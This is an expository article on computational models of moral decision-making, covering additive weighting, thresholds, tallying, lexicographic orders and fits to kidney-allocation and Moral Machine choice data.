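# Computational models of how people combine moral values with situational facts

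## Values, facts and the procedures that combine them

Computational models of moral decision-making are formal descriptions of how people get from the details of a case to a moral choice. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science build them, usually by showing people many short cases, recording their choices and searching for a formula or set of rules that produces the same choices. Some want to understand moral thinking, while others want software that can make or assist decisions, such as who receives scarce medical resources, in line with what the people affected care about.

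In an invented case, one kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A has no dependents, would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has waited 2 years for it. Patient B has two dependents, would gain 12 years and has waited 7.

The person choosing in this case has values, which are things she cares about that count for or against an option, such as saving life, protecting the people who depend on a patient, or being fair to those who have waited. She also has beliefs about the situational facts, which are the described properties of the case, such as B's 7 years on the waiting list. To reach a choice, she combines her values with the facts in some way. This step is easy to overlook because, when two people disagree about a moral case, others naturally suspect that the two care about different things or that one of them has the facts wrong.

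### Same values, same facts, different choices

Two people can share the same values and accept the same facts but reach different decisions because they combine them differently. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are each deciding whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney. Both care about years of life, dependents and waiting time, in that order of importance, and they agree on the facts about the patients. Ruth decides by the most important consideration on which the patients differ. A would gain more years of life, so she gives A the kidney. Daniel counts how many considerations favour each patient. Years of life favour A, while dependents and waiting time favour B, so he gives it to B.

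Daniel may sincerely agree that years of life matter most and still decide by counting considerations, because counting is quick. One could object that if he really held that value, he would not let two lesser considerations override it. The objection has some force, because if a person's "values" include the exact weight that each consideration carries in every decision, then many differences in combination become differences in values by definition. Keeping values and combination separate leaves room to find out which explains Daniel's choice. Daniel is an invented case, but Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation and found that they differed both in how much each attribute of a patient mattered to them and in how they combined the attributes.

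Limited time and attention can produce the same kind of disagreement. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat a moral choice as a calculation that nobody can carry out in full. People have to economise on how many affected parties they keep apart in their minds, which the paper calls breadth, and on how far they follow the consequences, which it calls depth. Someone who reasons to depth $H$ ranks the possible actions by

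$$\hat{M} = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, U(s(t)),$$

where $s(t)$ is the state of everyone concerned at step $t$, $U$ scores how good that state is, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Two people can share $U$, which stands for their values, and share a correct picture of how events will unfold, and still rank the actions differently because they stop at different values of $H$.

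Suppose each step in the kidney case is a year. Someone who looks 10 years ahead finds that either choice gives 10 years of life, and so chooses B because of the dependents and the waiting time. Someone who looks 20 years ahead also counts the eight further years that only A would get, and may well choose A. Kanwal and colleagues show formally that people with shared values can disagree in this way, but how often they do is an empirical question.

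### Policies, decision procedures and programs

Ruth and Daniel's disagreement calls for vocabulary that keeps a choice apart from the route to it.

A *policy* is any mapping from situations to choices. To write one down, a researcher first codes the facts as a list of *features*. With dependents, years gained and years waited as the features, patient A becomes (0, 20, 2) and patient B becomes (2, 12, 7). Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe a person's choices by a function that takes two such lists and returns the probability that the person picks the first patient. Given A and then B, that probability is 1 for Ruth and 0 for Daniel. A policy need not contain any steps that a person could follow. A table with a choice for every possible pair of patients is a policy, and so is a neural network trained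 to give the right answers.

A *decision procedure* is the sequence of steps that takes the facts of a case and a person's values to a choice. A *program* is a decision procedure in a formal language, which people can read, run and edit. Here is Ruth's, in a notation close to ordinary code:

```
for feature in [years_gained, dependents, years_waited]:
    if A[feature] > B[feature]: choose A and stop
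    if B[feature] > A[feature]: choose B and stop
choose either patient
```

The first line lists her priorities in order. Anyone who thinks dependents should come first can move that word to the front of the list and rerun the program, which changes the result for the invented case from A to B. Making the same change in the giant table would require finding and rewriting every entry it affects. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that reproduces given examples of behaviour, aims to recover short programs like this one from a person's choices.

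Every decision procedure determines a policy, but many procedures can lead to the same choices. This is the main difficulty in inferring how people decide from their choices.

### What a system computes and how it does so

The standard way of stating the difficulty comes from research on vision. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register, which can be described at three levels. The first is what the register does and why. It adds, because shoppers take for granted that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Addition is the only operation that meets all these conditions. The second level is how the register represents numbers and which steps it follows to add them, such as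 starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The third is the physical device that carries out the steps, which could be the register's circuits or a child with a pencil.

Marr used "computational" for the level that describes what a system does and why, and "algorithmic" for the level that describes the steps it follows. The first name is confusing because most readers would expect "computational" to refer to the steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on assessing AI consciousness, also finds it confusing.

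Checking a cash register's totals can't show whether it adds by carrying or by counting up one penny at a time, because both methods give the same totals. Different procedures for making moral decisions can also produce the same choice. Cousins and colleagues wrote five artificial decision-makers, each with a known procedure, to test methods for learning procedures from choices. One counts the features in favour of each patient, as Daniel does. Another gives the kidney to the patient with dependents if only one of them has any, and otherwise compares years gained and then waiting time. Both choose B in the invented case, so a researcher who attributes the counting procedure to someone who in fact goes by dependents will still predict this choice correctly.

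A different case can distinguish the procedures. If B's wait is cut from 7 years to 1, two of the three considerations favour A, so the counting procedure leads to A, while the procedure that starts with dependents still leads to B. Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio rejected their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because evidence from human perception counted against it, but they kept their theory of what the brain computes. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to rule out procedures, provided they test cases where the procedures give different answers.

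Models that work in very different ways can predict real choices about equally well, which makes it hard to tell which one describes how people decide. Cousins and colleagues fitted many kinds of model to the choices that 15 people had made between kidney patients. A weighted sum of the features predicted 90 percent of the choices set aside for testing, and a small neural network predicted 89 percent. The researchers' own model, which first simplifies each feature and then combines the results, also predicted 90 percent. At most one of these models could match the steps that a given participant went through.

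Marr's distinction is less clear in ethics than in the checkout example. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, observes that an ethical theory tends to specify both a goal and how to reach it, as does a theory on which acting well means keeping one's duties. He therefore takes a specific problem as a given theory frames it, and counts only the method of solving that problem as the algorithm. The boundary has also blurred outside ethics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes research into the mental steps a rational agent would use. This research applies the idea of an optimal solution to the steps themselves.

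A readable model's form does not determine what the model claims. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that choosing a formalism does not commit a researcher to one of Marr's levels. A program consists of steps, yet a researcher may offer it only as a compact summary of someone's choices. A researcher who claims that people follow those steps has to commit to more that could be proved wrong. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, does this for a task with no moral content, in which people guess the rule behind a set of numbers. His model proposes a limited number of candidate rules and weighs each against the examples. From the model's fit to the human data, he infers that a person might need only a couple of dozen candidates, an estimate that other researchers can check in addition to the model's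 accuracy.

### How researchers test such a model

The most common test material is the pairwise choice between A and B. In one study from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), each patient was described by four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 possible patients and 3,240 possible pairs. Participants judged 60 pairs per session for at most ten sessions, so each judged at most 600 pairs, and a model has to predict their choices on the rest.

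Other researchers use vignettes, short stories that people judge one at a time. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) reports a survey in which 101 people judged whether actions such as lying, stealing and euthanasia deserved blame, support or neither in 300 scenarios. Vignettes are more like the moral problems people face in life than pairwise choices are, but they take more work to model. Pairwise choices are already lists of features, whereas a person or a program must first decide which details of a vignette to code. In the 2025 survey, the coded features of one scenario included an armed attacker, a rural barn and the late hour. If the coding omits a detail that influenced people's judgments, later steps in the modelling cannot recover it.

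A sufficiently flexible model can memorise the choices used to fit it, so matching those choices is weak evidence that the model is right. Researchers therefore fit the model on *training* cases and measure its *held-out accuracy*, the share of choices it predicts correctly among the cases they kept back. Cousins and colleagues trained on 70 percent of each person's choices and tested on the other 30 percent, and they repeated this with 20 random splits so that the result would not depend on one lucky split.

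A held-out score has to be read against a floor and a ceiling. With two options, the floor is the 50 percent that random guessing would score. The ceiling depends on how consistent people are, which Boerstler and colleagues measured by giving the same people the same pairs repeatedly over two weeks. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, so a model that always predicted each person's usual answer to those pairs would still be wrong that often.

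Easy pairs have the opposite effect. In one, the first patient had 20 years to gain, two dependents and a 5-year wait, while the second had 5 years to gain, no dependents and a 3-year wait. The two also differed in weight and expected working hours, but over 99 percent of answers favoured the first patient. Ruth and Daniel would agree here, and nearly any procedure that counts these facts in the expected direction would give the same answer, so high accuracy is easy to achieve on a set full of such pairs.

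Researchers also have to decide whose choices to fit. A *pooled* model treats everyone's answers as if they came from one person. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) pools the answers of 132 people to compare them with language models, treating the proportion who would break a moral rule in a scenario as a single respondent's answer. Pooling makes good use of scarce data, but the resulting model can fail to describe anyone in the sample. If half of a sample decide as Ruth does and half as Daniel does, the pooled answer to the kidney case is an even split, which matches neither of them. The same study also fits a statistical model with a separate term for each participant, which allows some people to be more willing than others to break rules in general but still assumes that everyone combines the facts in the same way.

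*Individual* fits estimate a model for each person from that person's choices alone. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reviews evidence that moral judgments vary with culture and social identity, which is a reason to prefer individual fits when there is enough data. They require many answers from each participant. Cousins and colleagues had around 383 usable responses per person in one of their two datasets and around 330 in the other.

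### Describing a judgment and endorsing it

Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney rather than whom they would give it to, so their data are moral judgments, not forecasts of behaviour. A model of those judgments still describes people. If a program predicts every answer Ruth gives, then Ruth judges as if she were following that program. Whether A ought to get the kidney remains open, because getting from "is" to "ought" requires a moral premise that no record of choices contains.

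People also don't always decide the way they would like to. Cousins and colleagues require that the order in which options are presented not affect their models' predictions. If the probability of choosing A over B is 0.7 when A comes first, it must also be 0.7 when B comes first. Most people would endorse this condition, but they sometimes violate it. Suppose Daniel, when tired, leans towards whichever patient is on the left of the screen. A model that includes this habit will predict his choices better when he is tired, but a model that meets the condition leaves it out and so describes roughly how he would wish to decide. Cousins and colleagues see merit in both aims. A psychologist studying attention would want the model to include the habit, while a hospital that consulted Daniel about its allocation policy would presumably want it left out.

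## Weighing considerations by adding them up

Neither Ruth nor Daniel takes account of how large the differences between the two patients are. Someone else might let every consideration count in proportion to its size and then add up the results. The *additive model* describes a choice this way. It gives each feature $k$ a weight $w_k$, the amount that one unit of the feature counts for, and scores a patient $x$ by

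$$u(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k .$$

Economists and psychologists call this score a utility. Suppose Maya's weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained, 0.20 for each dependent and 0.05 for each year waited. Patient A then scores $20(0.10) + 0(0.20) + 2(0.05) = 2.10$, and patient B scores $12(0.10) + 2(0.20) + 7(0.05) = 1.95$.

A is ahead, but only just, and people who find a case close don't always answer it the same way twice. Modellers therefore turn the difference between the scores into a probability with the logistic function:

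$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\text{A}) - u(\text{B}))}} .$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large lead gives a probability near 1. Maya's difference of 0.15 gives about 0.54, so she is nearly undecided. If all her weights were ten times larger, one dependent would still count as much to her as two years of life, but the probability of choosing A would rise to about 0.82. The ratios between the weights show what matters more to her, and their overall size shows how consistently she chooses. A researcher who has only her choices can estimate the weights by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make those choices most probable.

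The formula assumes that enough of one consideration can always make up for a lack of another, and that a unit of any feature counts the same whatever the other facts are. Researchers can test the second assumption because it implies that whatever two patients have in common cancels out and can't affect the choice between them.

### Adding or averaging

Psychologists have tested formulas of this kind since at least the 1970s, mostly on judgments of how much punishment someone deserves. Much of this work follows Norman Anderson's information integration theory, which divides a judgment into two steps. In *valuation*, a person places each piece of information on a scale, for instance by judging how bad an intention was. In *integration*, the person combines these values into one response. Hommers and Anderson argue in *Moral algebra* that moral judgment follows definite rules at both steps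 and that some of the integration rules are simple algebra.

In the standard design for this question, an experimenter pairs every level of intent with every level of damage and asks for a rating of each combination. If people add, the step from accident to deliberate harm raises the rating by the same amount whether the damage is slight or severe. On a graph, the ratings for accidents and for deliberate acts form parallel lines. Unfortunately, averaging with fixed weights also gives parallel lines. With $I$ for the value of the intent and $D$ for the value of the damage, the averaging rule is

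$$R = \frac{w_I I + w_D D}{w_I + w_D}.$$

Experimenters can distinguish adding from averaging by leaving out one piece of information. Suppose the weights are equal and, on a ten-point scale, deliberate intent has the value 8 and moderate damage the value 5. Someone who averages would give a deliberate act a punishment rating of 8 when the description doesn't mention the damage, and lower it to 6.5 on learning that the damage was moderate. Someone who adds would not lower the rating, because moderate damage is still a reason for punishment and increases the total.

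Hommers and Anderson list several studies, published between 1976 and 1985, that supported averaging. They write the rule as "Punishment = Intent + Damage", where the plus sign stands for averaging. A weakness of the test is that people may fill in what the experimenter omits. Someone who hears only that a boy broke a window on purpose might imagine a large, expensive window, and then lower the rating on hearing that the damage was moderate, even if they were adding. The kidney cases avoid this problem because both patients come with a full list of features. But they can't distinguish adding from averaging, since dividing both patients' totals by the same sum of weights doesn't change which patient scores higher.

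The weights also depend on what the experimenter asks. Cushman (2008) compares two drivers, Hal, who hits a tree, and Peter, who kills a girl. Letting Peter off with a $250 fine seems as wrong as sending Hal to prison for years. Cushman proposes that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the person's state of mind, while judgments of deserved punishment are more sensitive to the harm. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, extend the point to blame, praise and judgments of character, and suggest that people give mental states more or less weight depending on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so in the situation. An additive model can accommodate this with separate weights for each kind of judgment, but weights estimated from one question may then not carry over to another, even for the same person and facts.

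### How much other people count

Some moral choices are mainly about whose interests come first. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model these choices by adding up people's welfare, with a weight for each person. If $R_i$ is the welfare that an outcome gives person $i$, then $i$ values the outcome at

$$U_i = (1 - c_i)\,R_i + c_i \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij} R_j ,$$

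where $c_i$ is how much $i$ cares about others in general and $a_{ij}$ is how much $i$ cares about person $j$ in particular. Nobody could learn a separate $a_{ij}$ for everyone they might ever meet, so the model builds it from relationships. There are six principles, each with its own weight: self, kin, members of one's own group, all people, people with whom one has exchanged help directly, and members of a wider cooperative community. The weight on self sets $c_i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of the other principles that apply to $j$, plus a term for any personal attachment.

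Suppose Maya can give up 3 units of her own welfare so that someone else gains 10. She puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, so $c_i$ is also 0.5. She puts 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on all people, and 0.1 on friends who have helped her. For her sister, $a_{ij}$ is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, and helping changes Maya's utility by $0.5(-3) + 0.5(0.4)(10) = +0.5$. For a stranger, $a_{ij}$ is 0.1 and the change is $-1.0$. So she is likely to help her sister and unlikely to help the stranger. An observer who learns how much weight Maya puts on kin can also predict how she would treat a cousin they have never seen her meet.

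Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that children learn such weights by watching other people's choices and inferring the weights that explain them. To test whether this is possible, they simulated a society of 20 people divided into two groups. A simulated learner observed between 500 and 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own relatives and group. It quickly estimated those people's weights accurately, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain.

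The learner then sets its own weights, partly by moving towards those of the people it values and partly by making them fit its feelings about particular individuals. In *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describes a learner who is raised among people who favour their own group and becomes attached to an outsider who doesn't belong to the cooperative community. None of the narrower principles covers such a person, so the learner can make its weights fit the attachment only by raising the weight on all people. In simulations where learners didn't adjust their weights to fit their feelings, the society didn't become significantly more impartial, however many people formed attachments. These results show that a weighted sum can be learned from limited observation and that the proposed mechanism could broaden people's concern. Experiments with children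 are needed to test whether they learn this way.

### Individual weights from the Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asks which it should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas, built from 20 characters, including a girl, an old woman, a female doctor and a dog. The characters may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries by October 2017, and the total later reached roughly 40 million.

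In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted an additive model to these data. They described the characters by 18 more general features, such as being female, old or a doctor, so that an old woman counts once under "old" and once under "female". They scored each outcome by a weighted sum of the features of the characters it would save, and used the logistic function to predict whether a respondent would make the car swerve.

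A visitor who completes one session gives only 13 answers, too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. A pooled model would avoid this problem but ignore the differences between people. Kim and colleagues instead used a *hierarchical Bayesian* model, which estimates the weights of a group and of its members together. The model assumes that each person's weights scatter around the group's average, and it estimates both the average and the amount of scatter from the data. Through *partial pooling*, it then adjusts each person's estimates towards the average, by more when that person's answers are few or inconsistent.

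For example, suppose the average weight on saving a child in some country is 1.0, and people typically differ from it by 0.5. Erik's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 2.0, with a margin of error of 1.0. In the simplest version of the method, his estimate is an average of the two numbers in which each counts in proportion to one over its squared spread:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1.0/0.5^2 + 2.0/1.0^2}{1/0.5^2 + 1/1.0^2} = \frac{4 + 2}{4 + 1} = 1.2 .$$

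If Erik gave sixteen times as many answers, the margin of error would fall to about 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 1.8. The method also uses connections between features. If people who care strongly about infants also tend to care strongly about pregnant women, Erik's answers about infants help predict his answers about pregnant women.

To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two used the same weights for everyone, one for the original characters and the other for the general features. The third fitted separate weights to each person using only that person's answers, so adding people to the sample didn't improve it. The hierarchical model kept getting more accurate as the sample grew. Kim and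 colleagues say it outperformed the shared-weight models because it gives each person individual weights, and the separate-weight model because it also uses what people in a group have in common.

Partial pooling works less well for people who are unlike their group. If Erik's true weight is 2.0, an estimate of 1.2 makes him look much more conventional than he is. The model also assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a group that splits into two camps.

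Larger samples give a better idea of how well an additive model predicts these choices. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted one set of weights for all participants to about 15 million of the decisions, each between two groups of pedestrians. A model with a weight for each of the 20 characters predicted 71.9 percent of held-out choices. A model with only two penalties, one for making the car swerve and one for saving people who were crossing illegally, predicted 63.0 percent. A model combining all 22 weights predicted 75.6 percent.

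Because people disagree about many of these dilemmas, no model that predicts the same answer for everyone could be close to 100 percent accurate. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the limit at 80.4 percent by predicting the most common answer to each dilemma. This estimate is high because they tested the predictions on the same answers they had used to make them. In principle, a model with individual weights, like that of Kim and colleagues, could exceed this limit because it can predict different answers for different people.

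### Close choices take longer

Some researchers also look at how long people take to choose, because choices alone reveal little about how people make them. Kim and colleagues did this for 22,451 judgments by 1,727 visitors from the United States. People took longer over dilemmas when the model's prediction was closer to 50 percent. This fits the idea that people compare the overall values of the two outcomes, because close comparisons are harder. It is weaker evidence that they get each overall value by adding up considerations.

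*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* models the comparison itself as a *random walk*. A person's leaning starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. It moves in small, noisy steps, mostly towards the option with the higher value, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. If the options are close in value, the walk takes longer and more often ends at the lower-valued one, so the model predicts both the choice and how long it takes. In the simplest random walk, which starts midway and has constant drift and noise, the probability of reaching a given boundary is exactly a logistic function of the drift. The formula for Maya's choice between A and B could therefore result from such a process.

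The values came from an earlier study by Cohen and colleagues, which asked undergraduates in the United States how much they valued, for example, a nun or a terrorist if a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points. The model used these ratings to predict whether students in Britain and China would choose to save one person or group if another would die as a result. In the first experiment, 32 British students chose between individuals, and the model accounted for 88 percent of the variation in their averaged choices and response times. In two further experiments, the options could also be groups of up to 53 people, and the model accounted for 91 percent of the variation for 58 British students and 93 percent for 39 Chinese students.

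The walk accounted for 93 percent of the variation among the Chinese students when it started 57 percent of the way from the midpoint to the "do nothing" boundary, but only 32 percent when it started at the midpoint. For the British students, the shift from the midpoint was 10 percent in the first experiment and negligible in the second. On this account, students in the two countries valued people similarly but differed in how reluctant they were to intervene. An additive model would represent this reluctance as a fixed penalty on acting, like the one Agrawal and colleagues attach to swerving.

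These percentages aren't comparable with the accuracies for the Moral Machine, because they describe averages over many people and trials, and averaging removes most of the disagreement. The roles also ranged from rapists and terrorists to orphans and nuns, so agreement between countries on many of the pairs is unsurprising. The Chinese students took part on their own computers while the British students sat in a laboratory, which might have affected how cautious they were. The study provides little evidence about adding, because the American students had rated each option as a whole, and their ratings would already reflect it if 47 nuns were worth less than 47 times one nun.

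### When one fact changes the weight of another

One direct test of the additive form is to look for choices that no set of weights could produce. In an invented example, Priya decides which of two patients gets a kidney. The first has two young children and has waited 3 years, while the second has no dependents and has waited 7. If the transplant would give either patient 15 more years of life, Priya chooses the parent. If it would give either patient only one more year, Priya chooses the one who has waited longer, because a year would make little difference to who brings up the children.

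The years of life are equal within each pair, so they cancel. Priya's first choice then requires two dependents to outweigh four years of waiting, and her second requires the reverse. Any additive model must give the parent the same probability of being chosen in both cases, so if Priya reliably answers as described, its best prediction is 50 percent for each. Giving each extra year of life less weight than the last wouldn't help, because the years would still cancel. Additive models fail here because the years gained affect how much the dependents matter. Procedures with conditional weights or thresholds can represent this dependence directly, and philosophers who are holists about reasons hold that it is common in ethics.

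Agrawal and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind in the Moral Machine data. In one dilemma, the car must hit either a girl or an old woman. In another, a second woman accompanies each of them. The two companions are identical, so adding them should not change people's choices. It didn't when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal, but when the girl's side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to spare that side if it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold adults, but not children, responsible for crossing illegally. They preregistered their predictions and tested them in a new experiment. The adult made a difference in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and made no difference in seven of the eight where they predicted none.

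Giving every illegal crosser a separate penalty, as Kim and colleagues' coding does, probably doesn't rescue the additive model. The adult next to the girl would then add a penalty. But in these dilemmas one group crosses illegally whenever the other crosses legally, so the old woman's companion should add the same penalty when the old woman's side crosses illegally. The people in the study showed little sign of this, though the evidence here is less firm because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

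A better way to fix the weighted sum is to add features for combinations of facts, such as "everyone crossing illegally is a child". Agrawal and colleagues did this in several rounds, using a neural network's predictions to find where the weighted sum went wrong. Its accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. The model is still a weighted sum that people can read, but much of the combining now happens when the features are defined rather than when they are added up. The list of features could also become very long, because the original ones allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations. With no limit on combinations, a weighted sum can reproduce any pattern of choices. The claim that people add up considerations is therefore testable only if researchers decide beforehand what counts as one consideration.

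The improvement of 1.2 percentage points is an average over millions of dilemmas, which can hide large errors about some of them. In one dilemma, the car could either continue and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The 22-weight model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The model therefore predicted that about 70 percent of people would let the person die, but only about 30 percent of the 2,541 people who answered did.

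## Thresholds, counts and priority orders

A weighted sum uses every fact about the patients and the full size of every difference between them, but people often decide with less information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define *heuristics* as efficient mental processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney might ignore how many dependents a patient has beyond the first, or how much longer one patient has waited than the other.

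### Defining the rules

A *threshold* replaces a quantity with a yes or a no. Someone who applies one to dependents separates patients who have any from patients who have none, and treats one child and four children alike. If $x$ is the number of dependents, the simplified value is

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } x = 0. \end{cases}$$

*Tallying* means counting the features that favour each option and choosing the option with the higher count, as Daniel does. Only the direction of each difference matters, so a patient who would gain 20 more years than the other gets one point, the same as a patient who would gain one more year. A single large difference therefore can't sway the result, as *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out.

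People can combine thresholds with counting. Suppose Nadia gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. Patient A, who would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 2 years, gets one point. Patient B, who would gain 12 years, has two dependents and has waited 7 years, gets two. Nadia therefore chooses B, although A scored higher in Maya's weighted sum, by 2.10 to 1.95. Maya's result depends on how many more years A would gain, which Nadia ignores. If B stood to gain only one year, Maya's probability of choosing A would rise from 0.54 to about 0.78, but Nadia would still choose B.

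Someone who follows a *priority order*, as Ruth does, decides by the most important feature that differs between the options. Economists call such an order *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a version for factual questions, called take-the-best, which ranks pieces of evidence by how reliably each points to the right answer. A choice between kidney patients has no agreed right answer, so the ranking has to come from what the person cares about. For the same reason, researchers can't defend a moral heuristic by showing that it usually gets the answer right, as they can with heuristics for factual questions.

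A strict priority order lets a tiny difference in the top feature override everything below it. Ruth would choose a patient who would gain 20 years of life over one who would gain 19, even if the second had two dependents and had waited ten years longer. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) identifies this rigidity as a problem when people face marginal differences. One remedy is the *lexicographic semiorder*, which *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines as a priority order that ignores any difference too small to notice. If Ruth ignored differences of up to ten years of life, A's eight extra years would not count, and she would choose B because of the dependents.

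The remedy can make Ruth's choices circular. Suppose patient A would gain 24 years and has no dependents, patient B would gain 16 years and has one, and patient C would gain 8 years and has two. Ruth would choose B over A and C over B, because in each case the difference is only eight years and the patient she chooses has more dependents. But she would choose A over C, because a difference of 16 years is too large to ignore.

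A *fast-and-frugal tree* combines thresholds with an order. It is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the decision. A committee choosing patients for a priority list might first ask whether a patient would gain less than five years, and leave out anyone who would. It would then include anyone with dependents, then anyone who has waited more than six years, and leave out everyone else. These three questions have four endings, whereas an ordinary decision tree, which can continue after either answer, could have eight. The committee could apply the short tree from memory. Its drawback is that a patient who would gain four years is left out at the first question, however many dependents they have and however long they have waited.

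### What people say they do

Some of the most direct evidence that people use such rules in moral choices comes from interviews by Keswani and colleagues. Between January and July 2024, they spoke online with 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs. The interviewers built the first pair from two features the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which the interviewers picked because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. Fourteen participants chose patient A in one of these pairs, and 12 did in the other.

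Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them said the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. In the third pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose A because ten years would allow a child to grow up before losing a parent.

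Four participants counted waiting time only when it reached roughly five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone beforehand that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so the four may have taken their threshold from the briefing. That would be a sensible use of the information, but a model of their choices might not predict the choices of people who hadn't heard it.

Participants also ignored small differences. Seven did this to reduce the number of features they had to consider, and one said that they looked at dependents only if the patients' years of life were close. This is much more like a semiorder than a strict priority order. When the remaining facts favored different patients, eight people based their decision on a single feature and four gave the patients points. One of the four counted three advantages for A and two for B, and added that A's advantages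 included the ones they considered most important. The next pair tied on points, so the same person used the most important feature to decide. A single person may therefore use several of these rules, depending on the case.

The interviewers then showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, such as going with one's gut or choosing the option one would regret least. Most said that giving each feature a weight best matched their own approach, and if-then rules also rated highly. This is weak support for the additive model, because participants who were asked about their weights said only which features counted for more, and a person following a priority order could say that too. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to the hospital.

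Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models miss the thresholds and how one fact changes the importance of another. They also criticise existing rule-based models because these might need too many rules to manage and don't adapt the rules to each person. But with only three pairs per person, they couldn't test whether anyone's stated rule predicted their other choices. They also couldn't tell whether the reasons people gave were their real ones.

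The interviews ended with a discussion of AI. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and so might rank the considerations differently. This worry might remain even if an AI system matched all of the participant's choices in a test, because the system could have used different reasoning. Keswani and colleagues expect such a difference in reasoning to reduce people's trust.

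### Do people keep to a strict order?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models from 2024 and 2025. The patients it described were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These traits combine to give eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and 289 people judged every pair.

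Some of the language models behaved as if they had a strict priority order. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient, whatever the other facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who drank rarely. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but could favour an older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine their values more flexibly than these models do.

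The human ranking pools everyone's choices, however, and a group can appear to make trade-offs that none of its members makes. Suppose that 100 people each follow a strict priority order, with 45 putting age first, 30 putting drinking first, and 25 putting health first and age second. Between a healthy young person who drinks heavily and a healthy old person who drinks rarely, 70 choose the young person. If the young person has also had cancer, the 25 who put health first switch, and the old person wins by 55 to 45. Because each participant judged all 28 pairs, researchers could check whether individuals make trade-offs too.

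### Editing the facts before adding them up

Cousins and colleagues built a model that can represent many of these rules and fitted it to each person separately. First, an *editing rule* for each feature turns the raw number into a score. The rule can leave the number unchanged, hold the score constant beyond a threshold, give each extra unit less effect than the last, or remove a feature that the person considers irrelevant. The model then combines the scores and compares the two patients.

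Editing a feature's values before comparing them can reverse a choice even when the priorities stay the same. One of the five artificial decision-makers that Cousins and colleagues wrote shares Ruth's priorities, with years of life gained first, then dependents, then waiting time, but it replaces the years with their logarithm, rounded down, before comparing patients. If the logarithm is natural, A's 20 years and B's 12 years both become 2, so the patients tie on years and B wins on dependents.

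This example also shows how editing one patient's number differs from ignoring small differences between two patients. After rounding, 8 years and 20 years count the same, but 7 years and 8 years do not. The interview participants who ignored close differences would presumably treat 7 and 8 years as the same and 8 and 20 years as different.

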